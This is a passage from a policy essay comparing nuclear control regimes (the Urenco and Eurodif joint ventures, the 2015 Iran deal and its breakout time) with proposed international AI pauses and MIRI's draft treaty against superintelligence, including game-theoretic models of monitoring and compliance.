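The IAEA's experts concluded that Urenco's arrangement suits partners that have already developed the technology, while Eurodif's suits those that have not. They pointed out that Eurodif's foreign shareholders could not judge for themselves whether a new technology was worth the money, because France kept the technical details secret. In a joint AI project, states without advanced laboratories might accept such secrecy in return for cheap access to the project's models. The United States and China have advanced laboratories of their own and would probably expect to see how the models were made.

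### Sealed machines and the 2005 study

Centrifuge suppliers later found a way to let customers use the machines without revealing the designs. Under a "black box" arrangement, the supplier builds and seals the centrifuges, and its own staff install them. The customer operates the plant but may not open the machines or study how they work.

Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, uses sealed centrifuges, as does the French plant that replaced Eurodif's in 2012. France, which had once kept Eurodif's technology from its partners, agreed to use centrifuges that it could not examine. They come from Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and the French company Areva owned in equal parts. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, governments must ensure that owning shares in this company gives nobody access to its classified information. The treaty also requires IAEA safeguards on French plants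 that use the company's centrifuges, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007).

Sealing limits how many people can leak a design. If 1,000 people have access to it and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is 63%. With only 100 people, it falls to 10%.

But a host that seized the plant could try to use the sealed machines to make weapons-grade uranium, even if it could not build more of them. This risk has not been seriously tested, because the United States and France already had nuclear weapons. The AI equivalent would be the network access to a joint project's models described earlier, which works only until someone steals the model itself.

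In June 2004, a few months after Khan's confession, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the expert group to study multinational control of nuclear fuel. Its report proposed five steps:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts.
2. Have the IAEA guarantee supplies, perhaps through a fuel bank.
3. Convert national plants to multinational ones.
4. Build new joint plants.
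5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop stronger arrangements for whole regions or continents.

All the conversions and joint plants would be voluntary, because the NPT recognises a right to civilian technology and the experts saw little chance of changing that soon. They acknowledged that earlier efforts had produced no tangible results, since economic incentives were seldom strong enough and governments took pride in having their own plants. The enrichment market also worked well. One Finnish power station had bought enrichment from three companies within two years, so it had little need for a share in a multinational plant.

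Later proposals included a Russian centre at Angarsk and a German plan for an internationally supervised enrichment site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011). Russia sold shares in its centre without giving buyers access to the technology, but nobody built the German site. The IAEA has stored uranium in a fuel bank in Kazakhstan since 2019. None of these measures could recover the designs Khan had taken. The Treaty of Almelo has been in force for 55 years, and Pakistan has had Urenco's technology for about 51 of them, so a joint venture can last for decades and still spread the capability its members meant to control.

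## Breakout time in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and in an AI pause

Any uranium enrichment plant could also make bomb material, so other governments need enough warning to respond if its owner tries to do so. In July 2015 Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) reached an agreement designed to provide that warning. Iran kept its enrichment programme but accepted limits that would leave it at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It respected the limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. As of the end of 2026, inspectors cannot say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

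### A year's warning

How quickly a state can make bomb material depends on its centrifuges, how much uranium it has already enriched, and how pure that uranium is. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, limited all three for different periods.

| Limit or monitoring measure | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
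| Research with uranium on only four types of advanced centrifuge | 10 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride in stock | 15 years |
| No enrichment at the Fordow plant | 15 years |
| International surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| International monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Iran also repeated its promise never to seek nuclear weapons, which has no end date.

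Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all of its roughly 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). If Iran enriched the remaining 300 kg further, it would have about a quarter of the material needed for one weapon (Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*).

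An example with invented round numbers shows why the deal needed all three limits. Suppose that making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes 6,000 units of work, and each centrifuge does one unit a year. A state with 5,000 centrifuges and no enriched uranium would need 14 months. Enriching uranium to power-station level takes about six-tenths of the work, so starting with a quarter of a bomb's worth at that level would cut the time to 12 months, and a full bomb's worth would cut it to six. With that full stock and 15,000 centrifuges, the state would need only two months. If the full stock were instead at 60% purity, less than a twentieth of the work would remain, and 5,000 centrifuges could finish it in about three weeks.

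The real estimates followed the same pattern. Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the negotiations and about 12 months under the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). It would have stayed at a year or more until January 2026, when the limits on centrifuges were due to start expiring.

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Barack Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant to give other countries time to organise a response. A State Department official called the figure helpful in "selling" the deal politically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

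Breakout time had serious flaws as a measure of Iran's ability to build a bomb. It covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. American intelligence thought Iran would need about a year to build the rest of the weapon, which it could do while producing the uranium. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the American government had long thought it more likely to use a secret one. The surveillance of ore and centrifuge parts partly addressed this second flaw, because a secret plant would have needed its own supply of both.

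### From withdrawal to war

IAEA inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. In February and May 2018 they reported that it had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz and had not enriched uranium above 3.67%, according to the United Nations. That May, Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose its sanctions.

The other parties tried to preserve the deal's economic benefits for Iran, but Iran judged their efforts inadequate. From July 2019 inspectors reported that Iran was exceeding the limits, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Iran's breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020. By March 2022 it could be as short as a week, and in May 2025 the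 US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week". US intelligence agencies still believed that Iran was not building a weapon.

Under UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the deal could complain to the Council that another was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them, which solved part of the problem that Bernard Baruch had raised in 1946. But Iran had said in advance that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so restoring them was likely to end the deal.

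The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020, but the remaining parties argued that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback five years later, and sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, three weeks before the resolution was due to expire. China, Iran and Russia deny that the procedure was valid.

By then the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The attacks came in June 2025, and the American bombing followed an IAEA finding that Iran was violating its non-proliferation obligations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger offensive, which led to a temporary ceasefire in April. One American strategy document claims that the 2025 strikes "significantly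 degraded" the nuclear programme, while another claims that they "obliterated" it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

Inspections were a key part of an interim deal between Washington and Tehran in June 2026, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the deal gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for such access (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

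In November the inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA's last estimate, from June 2025, put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the agency does not know. Grossi told reporters that Iran now wants a wider political settlement before inspectors return (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

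### Design or domestic politics?

The deal began operating in January 2016, but it could not work without the United States, which withdrew in May 2018. In practice it lasted less than two and a half years, though it remained formally in place for more than seven years after the withdrawal.

The inspection record suggests that the deal's technical design did not cause its failure. Iran was within the main limits when the United States left, and inspectors reported the later violations openly. The deal's opponents in Washington had fought it from the start. In May 2015, before negotiators had finished the deal, Congress passed a law giving itself 60 days to review it, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump ended American participation with a memorandum. A treaty might have been harder to abandon, though George W.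 Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

Elections alone can make an agreement short-lived. Suppose the presidency changes party in half of US presidential elections, and a new president from the other party leaves the agreement 40% of the time. The agreement then has a 20% chance of ending after each election and a 33% chance of surviving five.

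Critics of the deal object to its expiry dates. FDD's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, argues that it permitted a "massive future expansion" of enrichment. Iran's breakout time would have shrunk after January 2026 even if every party had complied. But its actual breakout time was under a week by May 2025, when the deal would still have kept it at a year. The US withdrawal brought the danger critics feared forward by several years. FDD also credits the 2025 strikes with setting Iran back more than diplomacy did, at least temporarily. That is plausible for the enrichment plants, but the deal also let inspectors know where the uranium was.

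Another weakness of the design was that Iran's main reward was relief from sanctions, much of which the United States could take away on its own. After it did so, the other parties had no adequate substitute, and they could not fully undo the progress Iran then made. State Department officials said that returning to the original limits would have left Iran with a breakout time of less than a year, because it had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if a party left, learned better training methods and then rejoined.

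American politics ended the deal, then, but the drafters had known about the opposition in Congress and had given Iran little protection against it.

### Setting AI limits by breakout time

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, would apply the Iran deal's rule to AI. Governments would set the limit on AI capability well below the dangerous level, rather than at that level, so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means a system that can improve itself without human help, or one that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

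The case for this rule is that AI systems help researchers build better ones, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system may take less time than the fifth before it. If someone cheats, starting from a model that is harmless in itself, inspectors could have only months to catch them. The target is longer than the one year used for Iran because forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain. A forecast could be three times too long, which would leave governments one year if they aimed for three, but only four months if they aimed for one.

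Under this rule, governments could allow more capable models if they allowed fewer chips. A stronger model with N chips per developer might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with 2N chips. Governments would also tighten the limits if someone leaked a better training method or released a powerful model for anyone to download.

The rule would be much harder to apply to AI than to uranium. Inspectors can count centrifuges and calculate how fast they could work, but nobody can calculate how many months separate one AI model from another. The margin may also be gone already. The proposal's author thought developers were only one or two years from fully self-improving AI, so restoring a margin of two or three years would probably mean destroying some of the best existing models. Inspectors could hardly prove that no copies had survived, and they could not recall the models that anyone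 can already download, which the author thought were six to eight months behind the best private ones.

Even so, breakout time captures a danger that a limit on capability alone would miss, because breakout time can shrink even if the permitted models stay the same.

### A frozen lead that shrinks in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect in a pause between two rival countries. The paper is a preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and has not been peer reviewed. Gan wrote it partly to test a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

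In the main example, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. Breakout time here is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly restarted development.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up, and most of the progress at the end has to come from the follower's own research. This is why the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The 12 months is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement.

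In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research at the start. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 13%.

After a year of the pause, computing power has quadrupled, and Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. The gap is unchanged, so diffusion starts at the same speed as before, but u has halved and the formula gives 8.2 months. After two years, u has halved again and the formula gives 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the breakout, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this change, because the lead stays at six months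 throughout.

### How much monitoring the rivals would buy

To find out when the pause stops being worth keeping, Gan adds a game in which each country chooses whether to comply. Survival is worth 1 unit to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 units from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

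| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

All of these values are assumptions, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. With these values, cheating is tempting, but both countries do worse if they both race than if they both pause. The threat of retaliation is also believable, because a country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

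Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, in findings per month, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which a finding would still come in time. If the other country can restart at once, w equals the catch-up time. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheat that escapes gets 3.2, and one that is caught ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Complying pays at least as well as cheating if

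e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring must therefore produce at least 0.383/w findings a month.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan assumes that it costs each country 27m units, where m is the number of findings a month, and that each country gains 1.5 units by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0). Neither country will therefore pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The pause can satisfy both conditions only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months.

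| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would lose more from the monitoring than they gain from the pause.

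In this model, the minimum level of monitoring gives only a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time. The other 68% of attempts would succeed, and countries are deterred only because an attempt is not worth the risk on average. A government that feared superintelligence would want a much higher chance of discovery. To hold the success rate of a breakout to 10% at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to produce 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the most that either country would accept.

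### What would make the pause last longer

How long the pause lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would buy twice as much and need a window of only 3.45 months. The pause would then hold through month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36 months would remain for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

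The pause can also last longer if the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify the work. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. When Gan applies the same cut to the game's 10% risk, the risk falls to 6.8% and the payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the pause holds through month 25.5. This result depends on the follower returning to its own weaker safety programme if it cheats, since otherwise the commitment would make a breakout safer too.

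Slow responses shorten the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The Iran deal's one-year breakout time was meant to cover this kind of delay, and the deal's sanctions procedure would have taken up 30 days of that year.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, and modest changes to the calibration move them considerably. If the leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the pause holds only until month 2.9. With the simulation's risks instead of the game's, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would at first rather let the follower win than restart. The pause then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4.

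The model also assumes that a country loses its position if it is overtaken, even temporarily. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the frozen leader, but the leader still finishes first after the scheduled restart. The game therefore describes a world where even a brief lead is valuable, perhaps because the country ahead can use it against its rival. The only downside of monitoring in the model is the resources it uses, though governments may care more about what inspectors learn.

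### Rivals of equal strength

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it catches up, which accounts for much of the leader's 12-month window, but a rival that relies on its own research doesn't slow down. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the two countries could never agree to pause, but they could at half that cost.

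If the rivals are also equally capable, a party that cheats by advancing in secret takes the lead immediately. How long the others have to respond then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures that lead in months of full-speed progress.

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, mostly copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
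| Follower six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 | Never |
| Equals, if a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equals, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equals, if an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, though Gan's reason is that a rival would have little time to respond.

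### Capping the growth of computing power

The Iran deal held breakout time steady because it limited the number of centrifuges as well as the purity of the uranium. The pause in Gan's model freezes what the AI can do but lets the number of chips grow, much as if Iran had agreed to keep its uranium at 3.67% purity but could build as many centrifuges as it liked.

Gan's proof that the window must eventually close applies only if computing power keeps growing. If that growth stopped, the follower's catch-up time would be as long in the fifth year as in the first, and the pause could hold for as long as the other inputs stayed the same. The rate of growth also matters. When computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable month moves from 18.9 to 10.9. Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, with a 12-month lead counted as decisive, doubling every two years instead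 of every six months would move the limit from month 12.4 to about month 41, if the planned pause were long enough.

A cap would be expensive because ordinary customers use the same chips, so governments would have to limit chip production or sales for every purpose. The model does not include that cost. Under a cap, the window would still shrink, though more slowly, because algorithms would keep improving.

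A cap would still slow a country down after an agreement collapsed. Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019, and about 17 months later its breakout time was still three or four months, because it had to install centrifuges and rebuild its enriched uranium stock. A country that left an AI agreement with a chip cap would similarly have to make or buy more chips before it could develop AI at full speed, whereas after a pause like the one Gan models, it would already have them.

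## A draft treaty against superintelligence, and what would wear it down

Gan models a pause that would end after three years, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the draft text of a ban with no end date. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI, which published the draft in November 2025, offer it as an illustration and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

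### What the draft would forbid

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Many existing models are free to download, so governments cannot stop people from using them but might be able to prevent large changes to them.

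Developers had already passed the main limit before MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and to allow for improvements in methods.

The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to judge what a developer intended. The American consultants of 1946 similarly wanted any unlicensed uranium mine to count as a violation.

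Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them while inspectors and cameras monitored their use. Training runs would need permission above 10^22 operations and would be banned above 10^24. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do a run that needs permission without getting it, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

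The treaty's governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, which would slow the loss of response time Gan describes.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. They might also want to deal with mass unemployment or concentrated power first. Each added condition would lengthen the time the agreement has to last.

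### Two governments with a veto each

The draft gives most power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision. A technical body does the daily work. Its director can tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Because of this rule, neither government could weaken or strengthen the treaty alone. If training methods improved and one government refused to lower the limit, the treaty would become less effective without anyone violating it.

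Inspections have a similar weakness. A member must open a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council approves the inspection, so either power could block an inspection of itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft protects and offers asylum.

If members find that a state is trying to build superintelligence, they are supposed to start with measures such as sanctions. The draft permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. Members promise not to treat a justified action as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025. Such a threat is believable against a country like Iran, but much less so against the United States or China, the two states the treaty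 most needs to restrain, because the attacker would risk nuclear war.

### The book authors' draft and the right to leave

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has a separate treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose limits on training and chips match those in MIRI's draft. This treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and a majority of the council could order an inspection or tighten a limit.

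This would prevent one great power from paralysing the treaty, though a great power might refuse to join a body that could outvote it. The book's draft also puts more pressure on inspectors, because a developer may go ahead with a mid-sized training run if the agency neither responds to its request within 30 days nor asks for more time. Under the MIRI draft, the developer must wait for written approval.

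The two texts have almost identical rules on duration and withdrawal. *Article XV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gives the treaty unlimited duration. A state may leave on the same grounds as under the NPT but must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it.

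These terms would rule out an exit like North Korea's from the NPT. But a government that wants to leave to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, so a run a thousand times larger would take less than four months. A state that started on the day it gave notice could finish with eight months left in the notice period. The clause would still give other states an early warning, since they would soon see that the state was keeping its chips.

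Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or the parties could keep important chips in third countries, which could confiscate them if a party withdrew.

A treaty of unlimited duration can still end. The book's draft gives the example of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations.

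### How better methods weaken a compute limit

How long a fixed compute limit stays useful depends on how fast methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The time it takes to fall a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^22, is

t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

By then, anyone could train the model without permission, and the 16 chips that would need two years today could do it in a week. According to MIRI, an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most personal computers. At the threefold rate, by the fourth or fifth year of the treaty, a home computer with enough memory could therefore train the model within a year.

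The real rate is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gave a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier found a factor of about 2.5 for image recognition, also with wide uncertainty. Both studies' data predate the "reasoning" models that have since driven much of the progress, so the current rate could be quite different. The table includes a rate of six, just above the 2024 study's range.

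| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 | Years from 10^27 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| 2.5 times | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column shows how long a ban at 10^24 operations would exclude a dangerous model that takes 10^27 today. Even at the slowest rate, that is less than 12 years.

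The council could lower the limits each year to keep up, but it would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters. At the threefold rate, that limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Inspectors would find this very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If progress continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

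### Why the draft also restricts research

To slow the improvement itself, the draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers train a model across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips. Officials would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that they would monitor it. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

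Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady yearly improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another invention like it could undermine the treaty with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach unlike current methods that needs far less compute.

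A research ban would have to be extremely effective to support a halt of several decades. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold fall would take 11 years instead of four. For the fall to take 50 years, improvement would have to slow to less than 10% a year.

Inspectors would need to watch fairly few people at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. As the draft's commentary acknowledges, a search for a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, so inspectors would have little to find.

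The boundary of the ban would also cause disputes. A team working on a medical model might discover a cheaper way to train any model, and could argue that its work had a permitted purpose. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft makes this harder to argue, because it restricts any improvement in frontier methods that makes AI more efficient to develop or use, as well as all research into AI beyond machine learning. But a broader ban would give many more scientists and companies a reason to lobby against the treaty.

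Permitted AI models might do some of the forbidden research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved since. If that judgement no longer holds, inspectors would have to check how people use existing models as well as which models they train, and the draft's commentary warns that this could become impossible.

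### Researchers and states outside the agreement

Research could also move to countries that have not joined. MIRI warns that even a few leading researchers could greatly help a programme abroad, and that a member state might secretly move its own research to such a country. To counter this, the draft would deny non-members chips and chip-making equipment, and make it illegal for members' citizens to assist banned research anywhere. MIRI also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them.

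MIRI accepts that outsiders could eventually improve their methods enough to cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little computing power many years. The state's existing chips would meanwhile wear out. MIRI's expectation is plausible if the coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies, which control nearly all production of advanced chips. The coalition would still need to enforce the ban against outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody restrained the rest, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

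### When the benefits become too tempting

Members might also stop complying because the forbidden AI had become too valuable to give up. Let G be what a state expects to gain by building it, p the chance that others catch the state, F the cost of the punishment, and D the harm it expects from a possible loss of control. The state complies as long as

pF + D ≥ G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's gain from cheating starts at 20 and grows by 10% a year as people find more uses for advanced AI. The state would lose 50 if punished, and it puts the danger at 20. The chance of detection starts at 80% and falls by 5% of its value each year, because better methods let a cheat use fewer chips.

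| Year | Chance of detection | Expected punishment plus danger | Gain from cheating | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60.0 | 20.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 69% | 54.3 | 26.6 | Yes |
| 6 | 59% | 49.4 | 35.4 | Yes |
| 9 | 50% | 45.2 | 47.2 | No |

If inspectors kept the chance of detection at 80%, the state would cheat in year 12 instead of year 9. If detection declined but the state thought the danger was three times as great, it would cheat in year 15. Stronger deterrents only delay cheating in this example, because the gain from cheating keeps growing and the deterrents don't.

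But the danger might grow too, since a more capable system could do more harm if people lost control of it. If the danger also grew by 10% a year, it would always equal the gain, and the state would comply even without inspectors.

The treaty was meant to allow safety research, but it could be most fragile when that research was going well. As scientists learned to control AI, the danger would seem smaller, and the most optimistic government might go ahead before the others agreed to lift the ban. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that, if states can reconsider their choices over time, pausing would stop being rational once a state valued additional safety less than getting ahead of its rival.

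### Why states might comply anyway

The draft lets people keep using existing AI, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters of them, so a state that left would lose benefits it already had. This gives members a stake in the ban, much as a joint project would. But the benefits of membership would stay roughly the same, while the benefits members gave up under the ban might keep growing.

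Keeping existing AI in use is risky because the chips that run it could also train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and shutting down the industry that makes them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Destroying the chips would give other states more time to respond to a state that cheated, but every member would also have more reason to leave.

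Another reply is that a government might comply out of self-interest. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' paper show how bad a loss of control would have to seem for that to happen. In one case, two rivals are equally capable, there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner gets all the benefits. If one rival pauses, the other does better to pause too if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If one rival races, the other does better to pause only if the ratio is at least 8.9. Between these values, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. If the loser received 30% of the winner's benefits, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

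A government that thought superintelligence could kill everyone might well put the ratio above 1.6. It would then want to keep the ban as long as inspections convinced it that its rival was complying, and the rising value of AI would matter less. But it is unclear whether governments believe superintelligence is that dangerous. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 as signs that they increasingly do. But setting up an institute is a much smaller commitment than giving up advanced AI, and Scher and colleagues thought that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

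Habits and norms could also make a ban stronger as it aged. Researchers would build careers in other fields, fewer students would learn how to train frontier models, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law, and that making dangerous AI research socially unacceptable would probably have a large effect. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid some especially dangerous genetic experiments.

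Bans on human cloning have also lasted for decades without intrusive policing, but few governments ever expected cloning to make them richer or more powerful. The norm against biological weapons was strong too, but the Soviet Union ran its weapons programme anyway. Norms would probably do more to keep scientists and companies from drifting back into AI research than to stop a government that had decided to cheat.

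### Could the ban last too long?

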